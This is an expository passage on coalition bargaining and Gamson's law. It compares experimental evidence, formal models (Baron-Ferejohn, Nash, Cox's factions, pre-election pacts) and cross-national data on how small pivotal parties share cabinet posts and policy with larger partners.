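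In both experiments, the strongest player joined most of the winning coalitions. Its one-vote partner supplied a quarter of their combined votes but got 44% of the prize on average in the face-to-face talks and 28% in the restricted ones. Personal contact may have made the divisions more equal, but the averages come from only eight and eleven coalitions, and the experiments differed in other ways. Fréchette and colleagues thought talks before a formal proposal might instead help the proposer, who could find out which partner would accept the least.

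Tremewan and Vanberg studied coalitions whose agreements could change. Players often left one agreement for another, usually because the new one immediately paid them more. Many groups settled on an equal three-way split, apparently because players thought it fair or wanted to avoid getting nothing. Loyalty also helped hold some coalitions together.

Under the Baron-Ferejohn rules, equal three-way splits made up only 7% of proposals in the first session and 5% in the second. A majority vote ended the game, so two players who excluded the third didn't have to worry that the third player would later tempt one of them away. A cabinet lies between this game and one with repeated renegotiation, since a small partner can bring it down but usually can't renegotiate every week.

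### From students to parties

A student in these experiments could commit a whole block of votes without asking anyone, while a party leader has to satisfy members who want ministries and may refuse to support a deal that gives them too few. Payment per vote imitates the need to share the prize within a block, but the block had no other members who could rebel. The larger block's modest gain in the three-player game may therefore understate the pressure on a large party to obtain posts for its members. The experiments also had no electorate to judge the deal, so players couldn't lose support by giving a small partner half of the prize.

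Researchers also mixed the groups after every game so that players couldn't build reputations. Richard McKelvey, who ran an early test of the Baron-Ferejohn model in 1991, suspected that proposers made generous offers because they feared retaliation. Fréchette and colleagues found little sign of this between rounds of the same game. But parties may face the same partners for decades, and they can follow a rule for dividing posts because they expect to need it again.

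The prize in most of these experiments was money, which every player valued in the same way and could divide almost exactly. In a real parliament, a small party C may want a particular law more than a third ministry, or find one of the large parties, A or B, impossible to work with. If C can't credibly threaten to join B, A doesn't have to outbid B for C's support, even though B and C have a majority together. The three players in the laboratory had no such dislikes, so the smallest could always threaten to join someone else.

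## Explanations for why posts follow seats

Of the six main explanations for Gamson's law, Cox's fits a party like C best. In his model, groups inside a large party can block a coalition deal just as a small partner can, and the model's estimates give C about 27% of the posts. The other explanations account for parts of the pattern. For example, pre-election pacts may explain the most proportional cabinets, and expected electoral losses may help explain why small parties get slightly more than their proportional share of posts.

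### Proportionality as a convention

Parties that want to govern together may prefer a quick agreement to the best possible one. If so, they could settle on a *focal point*, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, New Yorkers who had to meet a stranger but had not agreed on a time or place might go to the information desk at Grand Central Station at noon.

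People trying to meet don't care much where they meet, whereas each post that goes to A is one that C doesn't get. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason accept this difference but argue that a focal point can still help if parties care more about getting into office safely than about gaining one more ministry. Long talks are risky because a party that holds out may be left out of the next proposed coalition.

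A norm of fairness could also lead parties to divide posts in proportion to seats. Luca Verzichelli suggested in 2008 that strong parties may accept proportional shares to avoid looking greedy, while weak parties may prefer opposition to a grossly unfair offer. But a general norm of fairness would hardly leave the opposition without posts. It is also unclear why parties would consider proportional shares more obvious or fairer than equal ones. In laboratory experiments, players with unequal votes usually came close to equal shares. Party leaders may be following precedent, since most earlier cabinets were roughly proportional. That would explain why the convention lasts, but not how it began.

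If parties only followed a convention, the link between seats and posts should be equally close in all circumstances. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason instead expected parties to rely on it more when talks were difficult. They treated talks after an election as more uncertain than talks between elections, because new leaders, new programmes and unexpected results make it harder to know what other parties will accept. They measured complexity by how widely bargaining power was spread:

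complexity = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of all the parties' Banzhaf shares)

In the running example, each party's share is one third, so the complexity is 1 ÷ (3 × 1/9) = 3. This is below the median of 3.45 in their data, so the example is one of the simpler cases.

They fitted separate lines to four groups of governments in fourteen Western European countries. The table applies these lines to C as A's partner.

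| Bargaining situation | Slope of posts on seats | C's share of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, between elections | 0.76 | 23.9% |
| Simple, after an election | 0.81 | 24.3% |
| Complex, between elections | 0.83 | 20.4% |
| Complex, after an election | 0.86 | 20.5% |

The slopes rise as bargaining gets harder, as the theory predicts. However, C's share is almost the same whether or not there has just been an election. It is nearly four percentage points lower in complex legislatures, or a little under half a post out of twelve. Part of this gap may come from the method, because complex legislatures probably produce governments with more parties, and a straight line fitted to those governments has a lower intercept.

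Most of the differences between the four slopes are not statistically significant. When Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason combined all the data, complexity and uncertainty both strengthened the link between seats and posts, but the effects were significant only at the 10% level in the simple count of posts. Their explanatory variables accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in proportionality across cabinets. Cabinets were also less proportional when parliament had more parties, which fits poorly with the idea that parties fall back on proportionality when bargaining is complicated.

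The theory is still useful for C because it identifies when a pivotal position should be worth most. C's position in the running example is easy to understand, so C has a good case for departing from the convention. In a parliament with ten pivotal parties, a small party would have more trouble convincing anyone that the government needed it.

### Pacts made before the election

Parties sometimes agree to govern together before they know how many seats they will win. Portugal's Democratic Alliance did this before the 1979 and 1980 elections. After winning a majority, its members announced that they would divide the posts in proportion to the seats each had contributed, and they did. Carroll and Cox (2007) argue in *The Logic of Gamson's Law* that such a rule gives each ally a reason to campaign harder.

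An ally's campaign brings it more seats, but also makes a majority more likely, which benefits its partners. Since the ally bears the whole cost of its campaign and receives only part of the benefit, it will do less than would be best for the alliance. Promising more posts to allies that win more seats reduces this problem. In Carroll and Cox's model, the partners choose a number α between 0 and 1 before the election, and a party's share of the posts is then

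α × seat contribution + (1 − α) × share it would get from ordinary bargaining

With α = 1, the pact follows Gamson's law exactly. With α = 0, it guarantees that the partners will govern together if they win, but their bargaining power determines how they divide the posts.

Carroll and Cox give an example in which two equally strong small parties face a large party that could win a majority alone. If the allies choose α = 0, they have a 50% chance of keeping the large party from a majority. At α = 0.9, each ally puts more than twice as much effort into the campaign, and the chance rises to 69%. At α = 1 it would be 72%, but the burden of the extra effort would roughly cancel the gain. The best value is therefore about 0.9, so the allies choose a nearly proportional rule without considering fairness.

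These allies expect to win the same number of seats, so a proportional rule doesn't favour either of them. A and C are in a different position. Suppose C knew that the election would result in 45, 45 and 10 seats. Without a pact, it could expect a third of the posts on average, counting the times when it ended up in opposition. A pact with A would guarantee it a place in government, with a share between 50% at α = 0 and 18% at α = 1. Its share equals one third when

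α × 10/55 + (1 − α) × 1/2 = 1/3

which gives α = 0.52. If campaigning made no difference to the result, C should refuse any pact more proportional than this.

Before the election, C can't be sure that it will be pivotal. If A won 51 seats and C won 10, A could govern alone and C would be a dummy party. C would then get nothing from ordinary bargaining, but 16% of the posts (10 ÷ 61) under a proportional pact. A pact can therefore insure a small party against losing its pivotal position, but the party gets a smaller share if it keeps that position. Pacts also offer an explanation for surplus coalitions, which the basic bargaining models don't predict.

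The insurance works only if A keeps its promise after winning a majority. Carroll and Cox assume that the pact is binding, and argue that parties will honour it because they expect to trade votes and support again. A party that expects to disappear, or never to need C again, would have less reason to keep the pact.

They tested the theory on 47 majority coalitions in 27 democracies between 1997 and 2005, and on a larger set of Western European governments from 1945 to 2000. They counted a pact if the parties had publicly committed to governing together, or had implied it by cooperating closely in the campaign, for example by publishing a comprehensive joint platform. In the newer data, an extra percentage point of the coalition's seats brought a party 0.96 points of the posts with a pact and 0.49 without one. An extra point of the coalition's voting weight brought almost nothing with a pact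 and 0.38 points without one.

C has 18% of its coalition's seats with A but half of the voting weight, so these differences matter a great deal to it.

| Data | C's share after an announced pact | C's share otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies worldwide, 1997–2005 | 21% | 30% |
| Western Europe, 1945–2000 | 14% | 29% |

Both sets of estimates imply that C would lose at least one of the twelve posts by making a pact. The 14% figure is too imprecise to suggest that pacts give small parties less than their seat contribution. It is based on 40 governing parties with pacts, and Carroll and Cox then left out one party from each government. The newer data contain only 38 parties with pacts.

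A country's electoral system might encourage both pacts and proportional cabinets, in which case the pacts themselves would have no effect. Carroll and Cox therefore compared governments within France, Germany and Italy. Seats mattered more after pacts in all three countries, although the result for Italy fell just short of significance at the 5% level. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason, however, found no significant difference in overall proportionality between cabinets with and without pre-election agreements. They used a different list of agreements and didn't separate the effects of seats and voting weights, so their result weakens the evidence for pacts but doesn't directly contradict it.

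The larger difficulty is that announced pacts covered only 6% of the parties in majority coalitions in the Western European data, yet seats were also the main influence on posts for the other 94%. Carroll and Cox suggest that some of these parties had made pacts without announcing them. This is plausible, but nobody can count secret pacts, so the theory explains the most proportional governments better than it explains why posts generally follow seats.

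### Competition to lead the government

The formateur's large share in the basic Baron-Ferejohn model depends on a lottery deciding who proposes. If parties could compete for that role instead, each would give up some posts to get it. A might promise C five of the twelve posts for letting A lead, B might promise six, and leading would soon be worth no more than being a partner.

*A Model of Endogenous Government Formation* (Bassi 2013) makes the choice of formateur part of the bargaining. In this model, the formateur's advantage disappears, and the parties divide posts according to seats if they have similar preferences over posts. This fits the finding that parties leading real governments get about as many posts as partners of the same size.

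But competition for the lead doesn't by itself explain why seats determine the division. In the example where A and B bid for C's support, the bidding ends with C getting half the cabinet, as in Morelli's model. The proportional result must therefore depend on other rules in Bassi's model. Martin and Vanberg (2020) similarly note in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* that her result requires a specific bargaining procedure, whereas real coalition talks have few fixed rules.

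If A and B can compete for C's support by offering ministries, C should get a much larger share of them than Gamson's law predicts. Parties like C usually don't get half the cabinet, which suggests either that large parties rarely bid against each other so openly or that something limits how many posts they can give away.

### What voters can see

Voters may limit how many posts a large party can concede, because they can count ministries. According to research by Nick Lin and colleagues that Martin and Vanberg cite, voters expect coalition parties to receive posts in proportion to their size. If A brings 82% of the coalition's seats and accepts half the cabinet, its supporters may conclude that it negotiated badly. They are less likely to notice a concession in the details of a tax law.

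In Martin and Vanberg's model, two parties divide something visible, such as the number of ministries, and something harder to judge, such as policy on complicated subjects. Well-informed supporters judge the whole deal, but most voters look only at the visible part, and a party loses many of them if it gets a smaller share of it than they expect.

Suppose A and C have equal bargaining power and begin by splitting both posts and policy in half. A then has far less than the 82% of posts its voters expect, while C has far more than the 18% its voters expect. A would concede a lot on policy to get more posts. C can accept the trade without disappointing most of its voters, and its better-informed supporters will welcome the policy gains. In the model, both parties are better off if they trade until each party's share of posts matches its share of seats. C then has 18% of the posts but well over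 half of what it wanted on policy.

Unlike a simple convention, this theory predicts that parties whose share of posts is small for their bargaining power will get something less visible in return. Martin and Vanberg tested this with data on 5,910 ministerial posts in 308 European governments. They measured a party's bargaining power by its chance, relative to its partners', of joining a different government if the current talks failed.

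For the less visible reward, Martin and Vanberg measured what they call *policy risk*. A party faces a high risk if its partners control ministries in fields it cares about and hold very different views there. Giving the defence ministry to a partner matters little if the two parties agree on defence, or if the party's supporters don't care about it. Martin and Vanberg averaged this risk over the posts a party's partners held, to compare parties with different numbers of ministries.

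The Dutch government of 2012 to 2017 illustrates the idea. Mark Rutte's liberal VVD had 52% of the coalition's seats and the Labour Party (PvdA) had 48%, and each got seven of the fourteen posts. The VVD had almost twice the PvdA's chance of joining another government, so a split based on bargaining power would have given it nine posts and the PvdA five. The two parties disagreed mainly about the economy, and five of the VVD's ministries dealt with economic policy, compared with three of the PvdA's.

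There are 3,432 ways to give each party seven of fourteen posts. Of these, the actual division was among the best 20% for the VVD and the worst 15% for the PvdA, by Martin and Vanberg's measure. But the PvdA got the finance ministry, so the result depends on treating several less prominent ministries as important for economic policy too.

The same pattern appeared in the full data. Martin and Vanberg compared two parties that each held about half of their government's posts. One had bargaining power 31 percentage points above its share of posts, and the other's was 31 points below. The weaker party's policy risk was more than 50% higher. The estimated effect varied between governments, but it was significant and in the expected direction in about 90% of them. Measuring bargaining power with the Banzhaf index gave similar results.

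If C holds a quarter of the cabinet posts and half of the coalition's bargaining power, its share of posts is 25 percentage points below its share of power, a gap close to that of the stronger party in this comparison. C should therefore get ministries that protect its main interests, or its partner's ministers should be placed where they can do it little harm. A count of posts would then understate what C gained from being pivotal.

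The evidence shows what parties agreed to, but not why. Martin and Vanberg did not test whether voters punish a party that gets too few posts, or whether leaders expect voters to do so. A strong party might also take the ministries it cares about because it can, while the number of posts follows seats for some other reason. The policy risk measure relies on the assumption that ministers share their party's position and have real influence over their field, but coalition partners often try to limit that influence.

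### Compensation for expected losses

A party that joins a government can lose votes at the next election. Shane Martin, in *Bargaining in Legislatures, Portfolio Allocation, and the Electoral Costs of Governing*, argues that a party that expects such a loss will ask for more posts in advance. Standard bargaining models account for what parties lose if they fail to agree, but not for what they can lose by reaching a deal.

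Coalition partners' electoral losses can be large and unequal. In 2015, after five years in government with the Conservatives, Britain's Liberal Democrats lost 49 of their 57 seats, while the Conservatives gained 24. In Ireland's 2016 election, Labour lost 26 of its 33 seats after governing with the larger Fine Gael. Martin reports that in Ireland the junior partner has usually suffered most.

The minimum a party will accept depends on how many seats it expects to lose, how much it cares about them and how much it discounts the future. In a simplified version of Martin's model, this minimum is

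posts required = discount factor × seats lost × value of a seat in posts

Suppose C expects to lose five of its ten seats, values each as much as half a cabinet post, and has a discount factor of 0.8 for the next election. It needs 0.8 × 5 × 0.5 = 2 posts to make up for the loss. If it expects to lose eight seats, it needs 3.2 posts and would be better off in opposition than accepting its proportional share of 2.2.

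To test whether politicians think this way, Martin surveyed the members of Ireland's lower house. The survey described a coalition in which Party A had 80 seats and Party B had 20, and asked how many of ten cabinet posts Party B should get. Some members, chosen at random, also read that Party B would lose five seats by joining the government, and others read that it would lose ten. In both cases, Party A would lose few seats or none. Legislators gave Party B a larger share of the cabinet when they knew about its expected losses.

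Because the information was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference. This is hard to establish with real cabinets, where a small party that expects losses may also be the only available partner and could get extra posts for that reason alone. Irish legislators probably already knew that small partners tend to lose votes, so even those who received no information about losses may have allowed for them. The experiment may therefore understate the effect.

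But the legislators were judging what division would be fair or sensible, with none of their own posts at stake. In real talks, a party's minimum demand helps it only if its partner can't find another party that would accept fewer posts. If C asks for four posts because it fears the voters, A can turn to B, although B would probably want more.

Expected vote losses can help explain why C gets more than 18% of the posts, but not why it gets less than the third or half that bargaining models predict, because they should raise its share. The explanation also assumes that taking more posts doesn't increase the loss of votes. If voters blamed a small party more when it held important ministries, extra posts would do less to make up for the votes it lost.

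### Factions that can block a deal

All the explanations so far treat a party as one bargainer, but a faction within a large party may have enough votes in parliament to end the coalition's majority. In Cox's model, the leaders of such factions negotiate alongside the party leaders, and nobody has the right to make the first offer.

The result is easiest to understand through the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the division that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains from a deal, compared with what each would get if there were none. If A and C both get nothing without a deal, and C's share is x, the solution maximises

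x × (1 − x)

Multiplying the two parties' shares gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an equal split, but only 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15 for a proportional one. The best division is half each, however many seats the parties have, because equal shares give the largest product. If n bargainers can each block the deal, each gets 1/n.

A bargainer with a better alternative gets more. The Nash solution first gives everyone what they would have without a deal, then divides the remainder equally. Suppose that A and C are both united and C gets 27% of the posts. A's alternative would have to be worth 46% of the cabinet more than C's, since

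C's share = 1/2 − (A's alternative − C's alternative) ÷ 2

Such a large difference is hard to justify in the running example, where A and C can both turn to B if their talks fail.

Factions can also produce an unequal division. In Cox's example, a party with 40 seats governs with a party of 20. If both are united, each gets half the posts. If the larger party consists of two factions that can each block the deal, three bargainers each get a third of the posts, so the larger party gets two thirds. This equals its share of the coalition's seats, although nobody has tried to divide the posts in proportion to seats.

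The government of A and C has 55 seats and needs 51, so any five members can bring it down. A's 45 members could therefore form up to nine separate blocking factions, and C's 10 members up to two.

| Who can block the deal | Blocking groups in A | Blocking groups in C | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties are united | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A has two factions | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| A has three factions | 3 | 1 | 25% |
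| Every five members form a faction | 9 | 2 | 18% |

As the parties become more divided, C's share of the posts falls from half to exactly the share of the coalition's seats it contributes. Real parties are somewhere in between, because their members usually vote together but leaders must keep them satisfied.

### From factions to a formula

Suppose that every party has a leader who must agree to the deal, plus one blocking faction for every m seats. A party with s seats then has 1 + s/m blocking groups. If the government has n parties and S seats in total, it contains n + S/m groups. Each gets an equal share, so the party's share is

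(1 + s/m) ÷ (n + S/m)

The 1 in the first bracket is the same for every party, while s/m rises with its seats. Separating the two gives a weighted average:

portfolio share = w × s/S + (1 − w) × 1/n

Here w is the proportion of blocking groups that are factions rather than leaders, or (S/m) ÷ (n + S/m). If leaders control their parties completely, w is 0 and all parties get equal shares. As factions become more numerous, w approaches 1 and the division becomes proportional.

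If there is one faction for every ten seats, C has a leader and one faction, and A has a leader and 4.5 factions on average. C therefore has 2 of the 7.5 groups, or 27%. Factions make up 5.5 of the 7.5 groups, so the weight on seats is 0.73.

This is close to what Cox found in real governments. In his estimates, a party's seat contribution had a coefficient of 0.734 and an equal share had one of 0.269. For C in a government with A,

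0.734 × 10/55 + 0.269 × 1/2 = 0.268

or about 27% of the posts, which is 3.2 out of twelve. The result is close to the 25.6% from Martin and Vanberg's log-ratio method and the 25% or so from Cutler and colleagues' model of entry and posts.

The two coefficients add up to 1.003, close to the 1 that the theory requires. The predicted shares in any government therefore add up to almost exactly 100%, unlike those from the older straight line. That line adds the same constant to every party's share, whereas Cox's equation adds 13 percentage points in a two-party government, 9 in a three-party one and 7 in a four-party one. Cox's equation thus predicts a larger premium for small parties when they have only one partner, a pattern Browne and Franklin noticed in 1973.

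### Evidence for factions and what it means for C

A good fit doesn't prove that factions are the cause. The equal part of the formula could also reflect a custom of giving every partner a minimum number of posts, and the proportional part could come from pacts or voters' expectations. If factions are the cause, posts should follow seats more closely where voters choose between candidates of the same party, because politicians there can build personal support, depend less on their leaders and should find it easier to rebel. Cox found this closer match under candidate-centred electoral rules, which neither a universal norm of fairness nor a general focal point would predict.

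But electoral rules can affect coalition talks in other ways, perhaps by changing how often parties make pacts or how closely voters watch their own representatives. Better evidence would come from identifying each party's factions before the talks began and comparing equally large parties with different numbers of them. Identifying factions in advance is difficult because a faction's power to block a deal becomes obvious only when the faction threatens to use it.

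Another problem with the model is that its basic rule excludes parties the government doesn't need from the talks, but these surplus parties do hold posts in real cabinets. Cox allows for coalitions that need more than a simple majority, which covers governments that want to change a constitution or feel unsafe with 51 seats. Other surplus parties may hold posts because of a pact, so the two theories can complement each other.

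Cox's model may also explain why small players did much better in the laboratory than small parties do in government. A student with 45 votes had no faction to satisfy, so only two people could block a two-player deal.

The theory suggests that C gets more posts with a disciplined partner than with a divided one. If A's leader can promise all 45 votes, C can ask for half the cabinet. If A's leader has to win over several groups of members, each group can threaten the government as effectively as C can, and C's share falls even though C is no easier to replace. C might also gain from being divided itself. In the model, if C had two factions of five members, each able to block the government, and its partner were united, C would get two thirds of the posts, as long as both factions were prepared to bring down a government that included their own party.

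## Where small partners get more or less than usual

A small partner tends to get fewer posts if the government would survive without it, or if the larger party could find another partner more easily than the small one could. The difference is greatest under presidents, who stay in office even if their coalition ends. In parliamentary systems, it is usually less than one post out of twelve. These conditions may account for some of the variation between governments that Martin and Vanberg found.

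### Presidents who stay in office without their partners

In a presidential system, voters elect the president separately from parliament for a fixed term. Parliament can't remove the president through a vote of no confidence, and nobody else can form a government. If a partner leaves the coalition, the president may struggle to pass laws, but the president's party keeps its posts and can take over the partner's. Semi-presidential systems have both an elected president and a prime minister who needs parliament's confidence.

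The table covers coalition governments in 97 countries from 1966 to 2019, with one observation for each country and year. The leading party is the one that forms the coalition.

| System | Observations | Leading party got more than its seat contribution | Correlation between its shares of seats and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 697 | 36% | 0.74 |
| Semi-presidential | 478 | 44% | 0.62 |
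| Presidential | 376 | 82% | 0.60 |

Presidential cabinets scored 0.23 lower on average than parliamentary ones, and semi-presidential cabinets 0.06 lower, on a scale where 1 means that every partner's share of posts matched its share of seats. Presidents also kept more of the top ministries (defence, foreign affairs, interior and finance). Relative to its seats, the president's side's share of these posts was 15 percentage points higher than the leading side's share in parliamentary systems.

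Under the Nash bargaining solution, a partner gets less when the president can stay in office without it. Suppose the president belongs to A, and governing without a majority is worth 70% as much to A as governing with C. If C gets nothing outside the government, the two parties split the remaining 30% equally, so C gets 15%. If A lost office whenever C left, C would get half. A needs C's votes for a majority in both cases, but in the first it needs them only to pass laws, not to stay in office.

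Some of the gap may reflect differences between regions rather than constitutions, because posts also followed seats less closely in parliamentary systems outside Europe. Parliament can bring down the government in semi-presidential systems too, but cabinets there were less proportional than in parliamentary systems, so this power can't fully explain the gap. If the president's party leads the coalition in a semi-presidential system, its partners can remove the prime minister but not the president.

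### Rules that make a government hard to remove

Parliamentary systems differ in how many votes it takes to bring down a government. In the 100-seat legislature, an absolute majority is always 51 votes, while a simple majority of those voting would be 46 if nine members abstained. Some countries, such as Germany, also require parliament to agree on a new prime minister before it can remove the old one.

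Rasch, Forum and Bucur argue in *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments* that a leading party has less reason to give its partners more than their share of posts if the government is hard to remove. Their draft study covers 569 coalition governments in 30 democracies from 1945 to 2014. Because posts can't be divided, they calculated how many whole posts each party would get under the Sainte-Laguë method, which many countries use to turn votes into seats. For a cabinet of twelve, this method gives C two posts and A ten.

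Even by this standard, leading parties got too few posts in 45% of governments and too many in only about 20%. Other parties got too few in 19% of cases and too many in 35%. Rounding alone therefore can't explain the small-party bias.

The bias was weaker where removing a government took an absolute majority. Rasch and colleagues estimate that C would lose about 2.5 percentage points as A's partner under such a rule, or 0.3 of a post out of twelve. It would lose about three points if new governments also had to win an absolute majority in an investiture vote.

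Even this small loss may not apply to the running example. In minimal winning coalitions, Rasch and colleagues found an advantage for the leading party only under the strictest rules, and only if it brought no more than 38% of the coalition's seats, whereas A brings 82%. An absolute majority rule also gives A little protection if C is willing to vote with B, since B and C together have 55 seats. The rule matters more if C is willing to abstain but not to vote with B, or if B and C would have to agree on a new prime minister.

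The rules for removing a government mattered more in minority coalitions, which the opposition can defeat even when all the governing parties stay together. In these coalitions, most leading parties got fewer posts than other parties of the same size if a simple majority could remove the government, and more if removal took an absolute majority.

Rasch and colleagues also compared governments before and after Belgium and Israel raised the threshold for removing a government to an absolute majority. Belgium did so in the 1990s and Israel in 1996, when Israeli voters also began electing the prime minister directly. Direct elections ended in 2003, but the higher threshold remained. The last column of the table shows the share of posts that Warwick and Druckman's line predicts for a party of the same size.

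| Governments | Leading party's share of coalition seats | Its share of posts | Share predicted from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, before the reform | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Belgium, after the reform | 27% | 29% | 28% |
| Israel, 1948–1996 | 69% | 66% | 62% |
| Israel, 1996–2003 | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Israel, since 2003 | 47% | 54% | 44% |

Belgium's leading parties went from having a smaller share of posts than of seats to having a slightly larger one, but they had also become much smaller. The usual bias in favor of small parties accounts for about half of the change. The Israeli evidence is stronger, because leading parties got far more posts than expected for their size after 1996 and continued to do so after direct elections ended. Other changes in Israeli politics could have contributed, though.

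### Prime ministers' parties outside Western Europe

Most research on Gamson's law uses the same fourteen Western European countries. Bormann, Golder and Jang compared governments in those countries with three other groups of governments that parliament could remove through a vote of no confidence, in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?* For each group, they estimated how many more posts the prime minister's party got than another party with the same seat contribution.

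In the countries usually studied, the prime minister's party got two percentage points less than other parties of its size. That penalty was no longer statistically significant when Bormann and colleagues compared parties only within the same country or cabinet. It disappeared when they added Greece, the United Kingdom and the French Fourth Republic. In the other three groups, the prime minister's party had a clear advantage.

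They also estimated the relationship with log-ratios. The last two columns of the table apply those estimates to C in a government with A.

| Sample | Coalition governments | Bonus for the prime minister's party | C's share if A leads | C's share if C leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Western European countries, postwar | 344 | −2 points | 25% | 26% |
| 57 other democracies, postwar | 476 | 6 points | 23% | 27% |
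| 22 European democracies, 1919–1939 | 285 | 13 points | 32% | 40% |
| 26 Indian states | 111 | 9 points | 24% | 28% |

A small partner isn't necessarily worse off when the prime minister's party gets a bonus. The bonus was largest in interwar Europe, but seats also had much less influence on the division of posts there. C would therefore get more as A's partner in that period than in postwar Western Europe. In the other postwar democracies, it would get about a quarter of a post less, out of twelve, than in postwar Western Europe.

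As in the earlier regressions, a six-point bonus could be just the prime minister's post. That would not explain the interwar bonus of 13 points, or why the same post brought no bonus in postwar Western Europe. Bormann and colleagues found no consistent difference in parliamentary size, electoral rules or number of parties that set the fourteen countries apart, and they leave the cause open.

These results weaken explanations in which proportionality is a general feature of parliamentary government. When Bormann and colleagues added the prime minister's party to the equation Cox used to test his theory of factions, they found that this party got no bonus in the 14 countries but gained 7 to 13 points elsewhere. Factions may still affect how parties divide posts in those other places, but they don't explain why the party leading the government gets extra posts.

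### Radical parties

*Radical Weakness* (Sprang, 2026) found that radical parties usually get fewer ministries than their seats would predict, using data on 555 coalition governments in 33 OECD countries since the Second World War. Sprang tested whether these parties accept fewer posts because they care more about policy or because their bargaining position is weak, and attributed the shortfall mainly to weak bargaining power. The analysis accounted for possible differences between radical parties that get into government and those that don't. The conditions that helped radical parties enter coalitions were also closely related to how many ministries they got.

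Tan (2025), in *The quantitative and qualitative allocation of ministerial portfolios*, found a similar result for the radical right, using 22 parties in 74 coalition governments in 13 European countries. These parties brought 24.7% of their coalition's seats on average but got only 19.7% of the posts, a shortfall of five percentage points. Parties of that size usually benefit from the small-party bias, and Warwick and Druckman's line predicts 26.5% for them, so the shortfall compared with parties of similar size is about seven points.

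For a radical right party in C's position, Tan's equation gives

0.029 + 0.677 × 10/55 = 0.152

or 1.8 of the twelve posts, compared with 2.6 for an average party on Warwick and Druckman's line.

Tan also argues that these parties' posts are more closely proportional to bargaining power than to seats, because the slope on the Shapley-Shubik index was usually nearer to 1 than the slope on seats. But a slope near 1 doesn't mean the index predicts posts better. In a simple count of posts, seats accounted for 49% of the variation and the index for 41%. The index did better when Tan weighted posts by importance, but that test had only 53 observations. The two measures were closely correlated, and Tan didn't include both in the same equation, so the results can't separate their effects.

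Tan found no significant link between how much a party's manifesto emphasised a subject and whether the party got the ministry responsible for it. Radical right parties emphasised immigration most, but they often failed to get that ministry. If they accepted fewer posts in return for policy, they might at least get the ministries they cared about most. The finding therefore fits better with weak bargaining power than with such a trade, although a party can also win concessions in the coalition agreement.

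Slovakia's We Are Family had almost the same seat contribution as C when it entered government in 2020. It brought 17 of the coalition's 95 seats, or 18%, and got two of the fifteen posts, or 13%. Its partners would still have had 78 of parliament's 150 seats without it, so it wasn't pivotal. It also reportedly secured the transport ministry for an ally, and counting that post would raise its share to 20%.

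Schnose (2016), in *Mainstreaming the Radical Right*, argues instead that radical right parties often get more than their share of posts. Established parties may give them extra posts to keep the coalition stable. A radical right party may also want ministries that deal with social and cultural issues, while its partner cares more about the economy. If the two broadly agree on economic policy, the partner can give up those ministries without losing much.

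Schnose's main example is Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ), which got four of eleven posts (36%) after the 2002 election with 10% of the seats in parliament. It held 18 of the coalition's 97 seats, or 19%, so it still got almost twice its proportional share of posts. Radical parties can therefore do very well in particular governments, but the averages in Tan's data and Sprang's much larger sample suggest that they more often do badly.

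### Needed for a majority but without another partner

Power indices treat every coalition with enough seats as possible. But if B refuses to govern with C, or C would never put B in office, C is still pivotal in a government with A but has no other possible partner.

The Baron-Ferejohn model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all three parties are equally likely to propose, that shares lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay, and that B and C refuse to govern together. Let x be A's expected share and y the expected share of B and of C. When A proposes, it pays its partner 0.9y and chooses B or C equally often. When B or C proposes, it must pay A 0.9x. For C,

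y = 1/3 × (1 − 0.9x) + 1/6 × 0.9y

The three expected shares add up to 1, so x = 1 − 2y. Solving the equation gives y = 0.133 and x = 0.733. As A's partner, C gets 0.9 × 0.133, or 12% of the posts. If each round of delay reduced the value of the posts by only 1%, C would get about 2%, because A would lose even less by waiting for a better offer.

The same method gives C's share when other pairs of parties refuse to govern together. In the third row, B can't form a government with anyone, so A and C are equally likely to propose.

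| Pairs willing to govern | A's alternative to C | C's alternative to A | C's share as A's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, A and C | B | none | 12% |
| All three pairs | B | B | 30% |
| Only A and C | none | none | 45% |
| A and C, B and C | none | B | 66% |

C can do well without another possible partner if A doesn't have one either. A radical party may be in this position if its partner has also ruled out governing with that partner's main rival. If the talks fail, both lose the chance to govern, so neither can easily force the other to accept a small share. C does worst when only A has another possible partner, and best when the two large parties refuse to work together and both need C.

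Actual shares vary much less than this. In Tan's data, being on the radical right lowers the share of a party like C by only about six percentage points compared with an average party of its size, partly because seats strongly influence how parties divide posts, whatever their alternatives. Some radical parties also have alternatives, and others have partners that have none.

Austria's 2017 election shows how hard it is to judge whether an alternative is credible. The FPÖ had a Shapley-Shubik index of one third, the same as each party in the running example. The Social Democrats had said before the election that they were open to governing with the FPÖ, but it joined the conservative People's Party. It brought 45% of the coalition's seats and got five of the fourteen posts, or 36%. Warwick and Druckman's line predicts six.

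Tan considers this a poor result for a party that could apparently have negotiated with both sides. But the FPÖ and the People's Party agreed on tax cuts and stricter asylum rules, and the FPÖ would probably have had to drop much of its programme to govern with the Social Democrats. The People's Party could also have returned to the Social Democrats, its traditional partner. If the People's Party believed that the FPÖ wouldn't give up those policies for another ministry, it had little reason to offer one.

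## Policy and money won by small pivotal parties

Small parties may influence a coalition's policy by more than their seats would suggest, but there is little evidence that they do so because their partners need their votes. In the running example, estimates of C's influence on the programme of a government led by A range from about 17% to 50%, so they are much less precise than the estimates for posts. Some small parties have won large sums of money or important laws, but their partners often gave up little in granting them, and several of these parties failed to get what they wanted most.

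### Why policy is harder to count than posts

Several parties can want the same law, whereas only one can hold a given ministry. If parties A and C both promised higher pensions and their government raises them, neither made a concession. If only C made the promise, A may still have been happy to keep it. Measuring what C gained requires knowing what A would have done without C, which nobody can observe. C may also have exaggerated its demands before the talks, or won a promise that the government never kept.

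Researchers have tried three main ways to measure how much policy each party wins. The first compares the parties' manifestos with the government's declared programme. The second counts how many of each party's election pledges are fulfilled, and the third compares the cost of the measures in the manifestos with the cost of those in the coalition agreement. Counting pledges gives a small tax credit the same weight as a pension reform, and budget figures leave out most laws that cost nothing.

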